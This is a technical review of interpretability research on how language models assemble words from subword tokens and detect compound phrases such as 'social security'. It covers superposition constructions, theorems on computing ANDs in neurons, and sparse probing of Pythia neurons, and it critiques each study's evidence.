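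Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with access to relative position can single out the previous token immediately, whereas a model with absolute positions must first compute which token is adjacent. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) supports the claim about rotary models. It proves that a rotary head can put nearly all its attention on the previous token, and identifies a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that does so.

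The claim about absolute positions looks less secure. Kamoda and colleagues found attention to nearby tokens in the very first layer of GPT-2 small. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) also found first-layer heads in that model that strongly favour nearby positions, in much the same pattern wherever the current token is. The model therefore has some access to relative distance from the start. Yet in GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the whole residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. The local heads may spread their attention over too many neighbours, or later layers may be slow to use the information those heads collect. Training models that differ only in their position encodings would help settle this.

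### Predicting whether the word will form

If the model builds words mostly in its early layers, the activations there should show whether it succeeded. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 vectors in Llama2-7B for split words that the model built successfully, subtracted the average for those it failed to build, and scored new words by projecting their vectors onto the resulting direction. The AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction computed from isolated words still reached 0.91 on unseen words in sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

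These figures come from an easy version of the task, with only the fifths of splits that have the highest and lowest canonicity. The direction might also partly reflect the last token itself. Many of the failed examples end in a single letter, such as "show" + "n" and "media" + "n", and the test kept splits of the same word together but not splits with the same ending. But accuracy rose through the early layers before levelling off, which suggests that it depends on more than the last token's identity.

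### Stored entry or continuous transformation?

Researchers disagree about what the MLP does when it combines the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon. Their account builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats each neuron as a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector is the value the layer retrieves when the key matches.

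Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP instead transforms its input continuously. They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined, with no threshold, plateau or step. They concluded that this rules out discrete retrieval.

That conclusion does not follow, because retrieval of a stored entry would produce a similar curve. Suppose one neuron recognises "fo" + "lder" in an all-or-nothing way and adds a stored vector *u* to the stream *s*. Suppose also that *s* and *u* are at right angles and equally long, and that the intact word has the vector *s* + *u*. After scaling, the stream is *s* + α*u*, and its cosine similarity with the intact word is

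(1 + α) / √(2(1 + α²))

This equals 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1, then falls to 0.86 at α = 4. The curve is smooth even though recognition was completely discrete, because scaling changes the MLP's output after its neurons have responded. The experiment does show that later layers don't require the output to reach a threshold strength.

A better test would vary the MLP's input, for example by gradually blending the attention output for "err" into the one for "po". *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) did something similar with ordinary prompts, moving the residual stream after the first layer in small steps from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When the prompts called for different continuations, the model's final output barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then levelled off. The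 sharp change reflects all the remaining layers together, so it is not evidence that a single MLP retrieves entries. But it shows that a model can respond smoothly to one kind of intervention and abruptly to another.

The version of retrieval that Busigin and Pinter reject is also stricter than the one Geva and colleagues proposed. Geva and colleagues describe the layer's output as a sum of values weighted by continuous activations, as does *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's combined output was not the top token for any single neuron's output vector.

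A general rule might combine "eat" and "ing", but no rule gives the meaning of "food" from "fo" and "od", so it seems the model's weights must contain something specific to that pair. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested how well a simple rule works. They gave six models the two pieces of a word separately, added the resulting vectors, and fitted one rotation to map these sums onto the vectors of intact words. Among held-out words, this worked better for those with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots such as "progress".

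The sums matched the intact words well throughout Gemma 2 and Aya. In Llama 3 they matched only moderately, and only at the embedding layer, unless the model processed both pieces together. Peng and colleagues see this as a possible sign of memorisation. Even where the sums match well, this isn't clear evidence of a rule, since some pieces nearly identify the word by themselves, as "umeric" does for "numeric".

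Busigin and Pinter did not test whether the MLP stores what is specific to "folder" in one neuron or in superposition, across many neurons that also respond to unrelated words. They patched, removed and scaled the outputs of attention heads and whole layers, but not those of individual MLP neurons.

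## How could a layer detect more n-grams than it has neurons?

A layer can detect more n-grams than it has neurons if each n-gram activates its own combination of neurons and each neuron belongs to many combinations. One active neuron is then consistent with many n-grams, but a few together can identify a single one. Theorems about hand-built networks show that neurons can be shared this way, and some toy models learn to do so in training.

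### Sharing neurons between bigrams

A neuron can detect one bigram, such as "social security", by acting as the AND gate ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), with one input for each token. A trigram needs a third input and a lower bias, as in ReLU(*x* + *y* + *z* − 2). One layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so it could detect at most 8,192 n-grams if each one needed a separate neuron.

Suppose instead that the layer has to detect 100,000 bigrams, and that each bigram activates three neurons picked at random. Each neuron then responds to about 37 bigrams (300,000 / 8,192), so no neuron identifies a bigram by itself. To test for "social security", a later part of the model can add up the activations of its three neurons:

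- If "social security" is present, the sum is 3.
- About 110 of the other bigrams share exactly one neuron with it and give a sum of 1.
- On average, only 0.03 of the other bigrams share two or more neurons with it.
- All the rest give a sum of 0.

A threshold of 2.5 therefore identifies "social security" unless another bigram has the same three neurons. There are about 92 billion ways to pick three neurons out of 8,192, so the chance that any two of the 100,000 bigrams share all three neurons is about 5%. Gurnee and colleagues propose that early layers recognise compound words by this kind of summing.

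The example assumes that each neuron computes exact ANDs, outputting 1 for its own 37 bigrams and 0 for everything else. A single ReLU cannot quite do this. A neuron that detects both "social security" and "prime factors" needs positive weights for all four words, so it also responds to "social factors" and "prime security". With 37 first tokens and 37 second tokens, it could respond to as many as 1,369 pairs.

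Summing removes most of these errors, because a wrong pair is mistaken for a bigram only if it activates all three of that bigram's neurons. This is more likely when the pair contains a common token. If "of" were the first token in 2,000 of the bigrams, about half the neurons in the layer would have a positive weight for it. "Of security" would then have a 14% chance of activating all three "social security" neurons.

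The example also assumes that only one bigram is present at a time. The code still works with a few at once, since ten would produce about 0.004 false detections on average. But 100 would activate about 295 neurons, and about five absent bigrams would have all three of their neurons active.

### Why n-grams suit superposition

Two overlapping features interfere differently depending on whether one or both are present. Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.3. A readout along A's direction gives 1 if only A is present, 0.3 if only B is present, and 1.3 if both are.

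The first problem, which Gurnee and colleagues call alternating interference, is that the model has to distinguish A alone from B alone. A threshold solves this: if *z* is the readout, ReLU(*z* − 0.3) / 0.7 gives 1 for A and 0 for B. The second problem, simultaneous interference, is that the model has to treat a readout of 1.3 the same as 1, because A is equally present in both cases. The same formula turns 1.3 into 1.43, so the model needs a second ReLU to cap the result at 1.

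Rare features mostly avoid simultaneous interference because they seldom occur together. If two independent features each occur with probability *p*, exactly one is present with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and both are present with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.01, these probabilities are about 2% and 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature falls in proportion to *p*, while the harm from simultaneous interference falls in proportion to *p*², so the harm becomes negligible by comparison when features are rare. This fits toy models, which use more superposition as their features become rarer.

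Bigrams are an extreme case because only one can end at any given token. "Social security" and "prime factors" cannot both be the last two tokens, so they never both cause interference at the same token.

N-grams are also binary, meaning each is either present or absent. If A could take any strength between 0 and 1, a readout of 0.3 might mean a weak A or a full-strength B, and a threshold that removed B would also remove weak values of A. Gurnee and colleagues note that toy models rarely fit more than five continuous features into two dimensions, while models that memorised binary examples fitted many more. They add that the memorised examples were also mutually exclusive, which confounds the comparison.

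Finally, a neuron can easily distinguish text that contains an n-gram from text that doesn't. It needs only the current token and information about the previous ones, so its activation can be clearly higher when the n-gram is present. By contrast, a model may have to add up many small pieces of evidence to recognise that a text is in French, which leaves borderline cases.

However, n-grams are mutually exclusive only if they have the same length. At the last token of "social security number", the bigram "security number" and the whole trigram are both present. The layer may also represent the topic, language and part of speech at that token. If neurons that detect bigrams also respond to these, features present at the same time will again interfere with each other.

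### Storing phrases on a circle

Mutually exclusive features can be packed very tightly. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues show how to store any number of them in two dimensions and recover them exactly. Let *x* be a list of *n* numbers, with a 1 for the phrase that is present and 0 for all the others. A matrix compresses the list to two numbers, and *n* ReLUs try to reconstruct it:

*x* = ReLU(*W* *W*ᵀ*x* + *b*)

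Row *i* of *W* is the direction of phrase *i*. Place these directions evenly around a circle of radius α:

*w*ᵢ = α (cos(2π*i*/*n*), sin(2π*i*/*n*))

If phrase *i* is present, the ReLU for phrase *j* receives α² cos(2π(*i* − *j*)/*n*) + *b*. This has to equal 1 for the correct phrase and must not exceed 0 for any other. The nearest neighbours on the circle are the hardest to exclude, so it is enough to set their input to exactly 0:

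α² + *b* = 1

α² cos(2π/*n*) + *b* = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/*n*))

*b* = −cos(2π/*n*) / (1 − cos(2π/*n*))

Phrases further round the circle receive negative inputs, which the ReLU turns into zero. The weights and biases grow quickly with the number of phrases:

| Phrases stored (*n*) | Squared weight norm (α²) | Bias (*b*) | Bias × weight norm |
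|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 20 | 20.4 | −19.4 | −87.8 |
| 100 | 507 | −506 | −11,400 |

The radius has to grow with the number of phrases because neighbouring vectors must stay √2 apart, which is the distance between two features that each have their own neuron. With 100 phrases, each stored vector is 22.5 units long, and rotating it by only 3.6 degrees turns it into its neighbour.

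The construction fails if two phrases are present together. With 20 phrases on the circle, adding the vectors for phrases 1 and 3 gives a vector in the direction of phrase 2. The readout is then 19.4 for phrase 2, which is absent, and 17.5 for each of the two that are present.

Gurnee and colleagues predict from this construction that neurons involved in superposition will have large input weights and large negative biases. They multiply the two and compare the product across the layers of real models. The formula they print for the product, cos(2π/*n*) / (cos(2π/*n*) − 1), is the bias alone. The mistake does not affect the predicted trend, because the bias and the true product both become more negative as *n* grows.

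The larger limitation is that the construction could describe how the residual stream stores many phrases, but it does not explain how an MLP layer detects more phrases than it has neurons. Its input already has a separate entry for each phrase, so something else must have detected the phrase, and the reconstruction uses one ReLU per phrase. Only the two-dimensional vector between the input and the reconstruction is in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the weight pattern suggestive evidence, because they expect a similar way of removing interference to work with fewer neurons.

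### Theorems on computing many ANDs

Two papers address the computation itself. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called Universal-AND, in which a layer receives *m* inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to compute the AND of every pair. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines what a network needs to be able to compute any chosen list of *T* ANDs. The table gives their main results without constant factors. The error ε is the largest permitted difference between a readout and the correct value of 0 or 1.

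| Source | Task | Neurons | Active inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | Every pair, with a separate entry for each input | (log *m*)⁸ / ε² is enough | At most a fixed number |
| Hänni and colleagues | Every pair, with inputs in superposition | √*m* / ε², times powers of log *m*, is enough | At most a fixed number |
| Adler and Shavit | Any ordered list of *T* pairs | √*T* log *T* is enough | At most two |
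| Adler and Shavit | Any ordered list of *T* pairs | √(*T* log *T*) is necessary | Two |

In the first construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron has a weight of 1 for a random subset of the inputs, a weight of 0 for the rest, and a bias of −1. It therefore responds when at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read out the AND of two inputs, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both inputs are active, all these neurons respond. If just one is active, a neuron responds only if its subset contains another active input, which is uncommon when few inputs are active.

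Bigrams fit this task well. The inputs are the 50,000 possible previous tokens and the 50,000 possible current tokens, and exactly two inputs are active at a time. Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons and each neuron's subset includes each input with probability 0.15. About 184 neurons then have both "social" and "security" in their subsets. Their average activation is 1 after "social security", about 0.15 after "social factors" and about 0.02 after "prime factors". A standard bound on the binomial distribution implies that randomly chosen subsets would almost certainly keep this average below 0.5 for every wrong bigram, whichever bigram is being detected. The 8,192 neurons would therefore distinguish all 2.5 billion possible bigrams.

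The general theorem is much less efficient at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log *m*)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. The theorem describes how the requirement grows for very large *m*, and is little help in estimating how many neurons a real layer would need.

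A real layer also has no separate entry for each token. It reads from the residual stream, which has only 2,048 dimensions in Pythia 1B, so the token features are themselves in superposition. A neuron with 15,000 tokens in its subset would need input weights equal to the sum of 15,000 overlapping directions. If the directions were random, the interference from an unrelated token would typically be about √(15,000 / 2,048), or 2.7, which is enough to hide the signal of 1. Smaller subsets reduce this interference, but the layer then needs more neurons so that each pair of tokens still shares enough of them. Hänni and colleagues' theorem requires roughly √*m* neurons, although their abstract gives the larger figure of *m* to the power of two-thirds.

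They also prove that a layer with random weights already makes all the ANDs readable, if it is wide enough. The readout for a pair adds the neurons to which both inputs contribute with the same sign and subtracts the rest. A linear probe can therefore find an AND that training did not create and that later layers do not use, so a successful probe alone does not show that a model has learned to detect a phrase.

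### All bigrams or chosen bigrams

Adler and Shavit's lower bound comes from counting. If a network must be able to compute any ordered list of *T* ANDs, each list needs different parameters, and describing one list takes on the order of *T* log *T* bits. A network with *d* neurons per layer and a constant number of layers has on the order of *d*² parameters. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, *d* must therefore be at least about √(*T* log *T*). This means *d* neurons can compute at most about *d*² / log *d* chosen ANDs, or around five million for 8,192 neurons, ignoring the unknown constant factor. The bound also holds for networks that make some errors.

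The five million figure is compatible with the 2.5 billion bigrams in the random-subset example because the tasks differ. Random subsets treat all bigrams alike, so the layer's weights contain no information about which ones matter. That information has to be in the readouts, and each bigram needs its own readout. A language model has to connect "social security" to pensions and can ignore "of security", and storing these choices takes parameters.

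One MLP layer of Pythia 1B appears to have enough weights to meet this requirement for the 100,000 bigrams in the earlier example. Specifying which of the 2.5 billion possible bigrams they are takes about 1.6 million bits, and the layer has about 33.6 million weights. Storing what each bigram means would take more bits. Adler and Shavit note that their sharpest bounds assume a fixed order of outputs and may overstate the requirement when the order does not matter.

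Their own construction resembles the three-neuron example. Each AND has a random set of neurons, which they call an output channel, and both of its inputs feed into that set. This works best for inputs that appear in few ANDs, and they use it when neither input appears in more than the fourth root of *T* ANDs. For 100,000 bigrams, the limit would be 17 per token. Common tokens such as "of" would exceed it, which is the same problem that made "of security" look like "social security". A second method, for pairs of common inputs, gives each input a reusable code, and a third handles pairs of one common and one rare input. Extra layers then remove the remaining interference, so the outputs are exact and errors do not accumulate over successive computations.

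Storing features takes far fewer dimensions than computing them. A vector can hold *T* sparse features in a number of dimensions proportional to log *T*, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A small layer is therefore not enough to demonstrate computational superposition. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store *m* features as random directions in one vector and compute the AND of every pair with a separate threshold unit. If *k* features are active and *k* is very small compared with *m*, the vector needs about 2*k* log *m* dimensions for all the outputs to be correct with high probability when the threshold is optimal. With a threshold fixed halfway between one and two active inputs, it needs 8*k* log *m*. The vector is small in both cases, but each AND has its own unit, so the units that compute the ANDs are not in superposition.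 The same applies to the three-neuron example if every sum needs its own neuron in a later layer to apply the threshold. A small layer reduces the total number of neurons only if later layers can use its sums directly or need to threshold only a few of them.

### Shared codes in trained networks

These theorems concern constructed or random weights, and training may not find anything similar. In 2025, Braun and colleagues published an early toy model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the model's advantage to its architecture, which mixed other inputs into the target outputs. Without this mixing, the model did no better than a baseline that computed 50 functions and ignored the other 50.

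Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the training objective. Their network had to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which two were active on average. Trained to minimise the squared error, it learned only half of the functions. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of the loss from computing only half of them.

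The trained network uses five to seven neurons for each function, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. To test whether the combination of neurons identifies the function, the researchers took the activations from one input and placed them on the neurons used for another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the one for the second input.

This is good evidence that training can produce a shared code, but each function in this task depends on only one input, whereas a bigram depends on two. Language models also train on a different objective, the probability they give to the correct next token. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit came closer to bigram detection by training small networks on sparse sets of ANDs. Shi and colleagues report that the signs of the learned weights showed patterns like the output channels. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), networks trained to compute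 every pairwise AND instead learned dense circuits, which suggests that the form of sharing depends on which ANDs the task requires.

Hänni and colleagues expect a network that relies heavily on superposition to spread most features over many neurons, as in the random-subset example, where each bigram has 184. They contrast this with the small groups of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words. But more neurons may respond to "social security" than the three a probe needs to recognise it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the full group may be much larger, because extra neurons would widen the gap between the correct phrase and its competitors even when a few are enough to identify it.

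## What did sparse probing find in the neurons for compound words?

In the early layers of Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that almost perfectly separate a compound such as "social security" from other phrases containing one of its words. In wider text, the same neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three such neurons still isolate "social security" from nearly everything else. These results are good evidence of polysemantic neurons and a distributed representation, but weaker evidence of superposition, because Gurnee and colleagues did not count how many phrases a layer detects or test whether the model uses these neurons to recognise compounds.

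### How a sparse probe works

A probe that can use every neuron in a layer shows only that the layer contains some piece of information. A *k*-sparse probe can use at most *k* neurons, so it also shows which neurons carry the information. If *S* is the chosen set of neurons, the probe estimates the probability that a feature is present as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c* − Σ *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ))

The sum is over the neurons in *S*, *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, and training sets the weights *w*ⱼ and the constant *c*. When *k* = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation.

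The difficulty lies in choosing *S*, since a layer has billions of possible sets of even three neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods:

- **Mean difference** scores each neuron by its average activation when the feature is present minus its average when the feature is absent, and keeps the *k* highest. It can pick neurons that duplicate one another.
- **L1 regularisation** trains a probe on many neurons with a penalty on large weights, and keeps the *k* neurons with the largest weights.
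- **Adaptive thresholding** trains a probe on many neurons, discards those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until *k* remain.
- **Optimal sparse probing** searches for the set of *k* neurons that is provably the best.

The guarantee in the last method is limited. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues searched only the 50 neurons with the highest mean difference, and the search often timed out after one minute.

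They scored the probes on text held out from training. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true examples that it finds. The main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores for more than 100 features, including compound words, parts of speech and programming languages, using the best layer for each feature and model.

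| Selection method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 regularisation | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The choice of method makes little difference, so the findings probably don't depend on it. However, the scores for random neurons show that a probe can do fairly well with neurons that have no special connection to the feature.

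### The compound-word data

To find compounds, Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common alphabetical bigrams in held-out text from the Pile, the public dataset EleutherAI used to train Pythia. They kept a bigram only if the probability of each word given the other was below 0.3, since otherwise a probe could succeed by recognising one word. They then picked 21 by hand for having a meaning different from that of the separate words, including "blood pressure", "credit card", "living room" and "prime factors". Some of the other bigrams they picked, such as "federal government", mean roughly what their parts suggest.

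Each compound had three sets of sequences, all 24 tokens long. For "social security", they were:

- 2,000 sequences ending in "social security"
- 4,000 ending in "social" and a different word, such as "social worker"
- 4,000 ending in a different word and "security", such as "national security"

The probe used the activations at the last token. A neuron that responded to "security" after any word would fire on 6,000 sequences, of which 2,000 contain "social security". Its precision would be 0.33 and its F1 score 0.5. A neuron that responded whenever the previous token was "social" would score the same. A much higher score therefore requires information about both words.

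A probe with two neurons could get this information by combining a neuron for one word with a neuron for the other. A probe that succeeds with a single neuron can't be doing this, so the results for *k* = 1 are especially important.

The data have two limitations. First, text before "social security" may mention taxes or benefits, so a neuron might combine "security" with that topic rather than with the word "social". Second, every compound consists of two whole-word tokens, so it is only an inference that the results extend to words like "northeastern", which the tokenizer splits into meaningless pieces.

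Gurnee and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They left out layer 0 because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token's embedding. At "security", it has no information about whether the previous token was "social".

### Single neurons and unrelated phrases

For each compound, the probes found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the near misses. In Pythia 1B, one to five neurons usually scored notably higher than the rest, but the top 50 all had high scores.

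When Gurnee and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations on a much wider range of text, they found responses to unrelated phrases. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" (as in "International Covenant") and many other phrases. Someone looking only at its strongest activations would have missed this, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of training text were on the "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty).

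The neurons could score high on the test and still respond to unrelated phrases because the test contained only near misses. A neuron can distinguish "prime factors" from "prime minister" and "risk factors" while responding to thousands of phrases that the test left out. Gurnee and colleagues encountered the same problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on paper titles. Most of the rest were on section headings.

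Polysemantic neurons like these don't seem to be rare. Gurnee and colleagues also show unrelated n-grams that activate neuron 0 in layer 1 of each of the seven models. A neuron's number has nothing to do with what it detects, so these neurons are a more representative sample than neurons chosen by a probe.

They also report that all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which they consider consistent with superposition. But the test's design would produce this result anyway, because there are four times as many near misses as true examples. If a neuron misses 5% of the 2,000 true examples and wrongly responds to 5% of the 8,000 near misses, its recall is 0.95 but its precision is only 1,900 / 2,300, or 0.83. The probes also gave extra weight to true examples to compensate for their smaller number, which favours recall further. In any case, precision on this test reflects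 confusion with phrases that share a word, whereas superposition concerns unrelated phrases.

Chance is a more serious concern, because the probe picks the best neurons out of thousands. Suppose an MLP layer has 8,192 neurons with random input weights, and only the previous and current tokens affect a neuron's input, each adding an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a token adds more than 2.29 is 1.1%. The chance that "social" and "security" both do is 1.1% squared, or about 1 in 8,200, so the layer should contain about one neuron that receives this much from both.

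With a threshold of 4.58, this neuron would respond to "social security" and to only about 1.1% of the near misses, for an F1 score of about 0.98. It would also respond to roughly 1.5 million of the 2.5 billion possible bigrams, so it would be highly polysemantic.

Real layers are noisier, because the rest of the text also affects each neuron. But the example shows that a high score and many unrelated responses don't prove that training built a detector for the compound. A good control would keep the trained attention heads and randomise the MLP weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed how much such controls can matter in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained and randomly initialised Pythia models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to extract features from activations. In many settings,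 the usual quality measures did not distinguish the two.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues next looked at three neurons from the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each is mostly inactive for phrases that contain only one of the two words. But each also responds to other inputs, some of which activate it more strongly than "social security" does, so no threshold on a single neuron would isolate the compound.

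When they added the three activations, the sum separated "social security" almost completely from every other token combination they observed. They give similar examples from layers 1–3 of Pythia 1B for all 21 compounds. They describe this result as the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

This result is clear evidence that a few polysemantic neurons can jointly identify a phrase. It does not show that the layer lacked room for dedicated neurons, since giving each of the 21 compounds three neurons of its own would take 63 of the layer's 8,192 neurons. The experiment did not measure how many other phrases the layer identifies.

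The result also does not show that the model itself adds up these activations. A later layer can read the sum only if the three neurons' output vectors share a component, and the probe does not use output vectors.

Ablation, which means removing or fixing a neuron's activation, would be a more direct test. If the model uses the three neurons to recognise the compound, ablating them at "security" should change its predictions after "social security" much more than after "national security". Gurnee and colleagues did not report ablating the compound-word neurons, but they did ablate neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by an average of 8% on French sequences and hardly affected other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one such neuron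 raised the loss by only 0.2%.

### Neurons against random directions

If the features were rotated away from the neurons without superposition, individual neurons should detect a compound no better than other directions do.

Gurnee and colleagues found that individual neurons in layers 1–4 of Pythia 1B predicted the compounds better than random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer did. They made the mixtures by multiplying the layer's activations by a random square matrix, and used five such matrices. From each group, they picked the 100 neurons or mixtures with the largest mean difference, trained a single-input probe on each, and compared the 50 best.

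They think the test understates the neurons' advantage, because the mixtures can benefit from the topic of the surrounding text and the task involves only near misses. The result is good evidence that information about a compound is concentrated in a limited number of neurons.

But comparing neurons with random mixtures cannot distinguish shared neurons from dedicated ones, since both would outperform the mixtures. It also cannot rule out rotations that involve only a few neurons. If two compounds share two neurons, as in the rotated example with activations of (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron still carries a signal of 0.71 for "social security". A random mixture of 8,192 neurons typically carries the same signal but about 90 times as much noise, if the noise in each neuron is independent and of similar size. Even the best of 8,192 mixtures would have only about four times the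 typical signal, so the individual neurons would easily outperform the mixtures even though no feature had its own neuron.

### How many neurons does each compound use?

Gurnee and colleagues measured the probe's logistic loss as well as F1, because F1 stops improving once the probe classifies every example correctly and so cannot show how many neurons represent a compound. Logistic loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the compound and its competitors widens.

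As *k* increased, the loss at first followed a power law, with each doubling of *k* reducing it by about the same proportion. The curve then reached a kink, after which extra neurons brought no improvement. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the kink may indicate the "true" number of neurons that represent the compound. Probes using neurons generally had a lower loss than probes using random mixtures.

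The kink gives an estimate of the group's size, but it also depends on the probe. Each compound had at most 10,000 sequences, and with limited data a probe may not benefit from neurons that carry a weak signal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons when others carry the same information. A probe may also include neurons that respond to the topic but play no part in detecting the phrase. We therefore can't tell from the kink whether "social security" has a small group of neurons or the hundreds that the random-subset construction would use.

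### Large weights and negative biases

The weights also provide evidence of superposition that doesn't depend on probes. If the circle construction is a good guide, superposition should make the product of a neuron's input weight norm and its bias strongly negative. Gurnee and colleagues found a striking difference in this product between the early layers and the rest in all seven models, and concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition.

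One would also expect a strongly negative product from a neuron that detects a single phrase. The AND gate ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) has a weight vector of length 1.41 and a bias of −1, so its product is −1.41. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 10 gives ReLU(10*x* + 10*y* − 10), which detects the same phrase but has a product of −141. The product therefore reflects how strongly and selectively a neuron responds, as well as any sharing between phrases.

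Later evidence supports this alternative. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in each model. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold. These neurons typically had larger weights and a larger negative bias than others in the same layer. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning, and most had a clear interpretation.

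The most common type of neuron responded to one particular token, and these neurons were mostly in the first two layers. Single-token detectors could therefore account for part of the pattern in early layers. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that in small artificial networks, neurons with negative biases each responded to one feature, while those with positive biases were polysemantic, which is the opposite of what the superposition account predicts.

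Given these findings, the weight pattern is only weak evidence of superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that other factors could explain it. The findings do not refute the comparison between layers, because the GPT-2 study compared neurons within a layer and the toy networks performed a different task.

### Model size

To study the effect of scale, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes with *k* from 256 down to 1 on all seven models. For programming languages and facts about people, probes using few neurons did better on larger models. For compounds, the relationship between *k* and accuracy hardly changed with model size, although the largest model has over 40 times as many neurons as the smallest.

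They suggest that models learn the most useful features first, so even a small model learns common compounds and represents them much as a large one does. The compounds tested all come from the thousand most common bigrams, which fits this explanation. Rarer phrases might behave differently.

Similar scores across model sizes wouldn't show that superposition stays the same as models grow. A larger model might have a neuron dedicated to "social security", while a smaller one uses a neuron that also responds to "prime factors". Both neurons could score nearly 1 on a test that includes only near misses. To measure how superposition changes, researchers would have to compare the neurons' responses to unrelated phrases across model sizes.

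The seven models also all belong to the Pythia family and were trained on the same data in the same order. Gurnee and colleagues think their findings are unlikely to be specific to Pythia, but do not rule it out.

### What later studies add

Neel Nanda, who supervised the work of Gurnee and colleagues, later described it as some of the first evidence that superposition occurs in language models, and wrote that its results had largely held up. Later studies have mostly tested parts of the argument, using other features, models or methods. The best-supported part is the location in the early layers, since Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments also point there, though not to individual neurons.

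The largest open question is whether the model uses the neurons a probe selects. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, tested this on neurons that distinguish German from English in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They found 229 neurons with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point during training. For most of them, replacing the activation with its average had no noticeable effect on the model's loss at any stage. One neuron was an exception, and ablating it in the final model raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. These results show that a high probe score is poor evidence that a neuron matters, but they don't give a direct estimate for the compound-word neurons, because many of the 229 were accurate only briefly, early in training.

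The same study extended the work on n-grams to later layers. It identified 189 German three-token sequences that the model predicts much better when its German neuron is active. The model's detectors for these sequences did not correspond to single neurons. Quirke and colleagues speculate that requiring a German context reduces interference, because unrelated text is then less likely to activate a detector, but they did not test this. The finding may not apply to n-grams in general, because they chose sequences for which the German neuron mattered.

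More recent work has added causal tests to sparse probing. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), for example, selects neurons with a sparse probe, then tests their effect with activation patching and ablation. The same combination would also suit the study of compound-word neurons.

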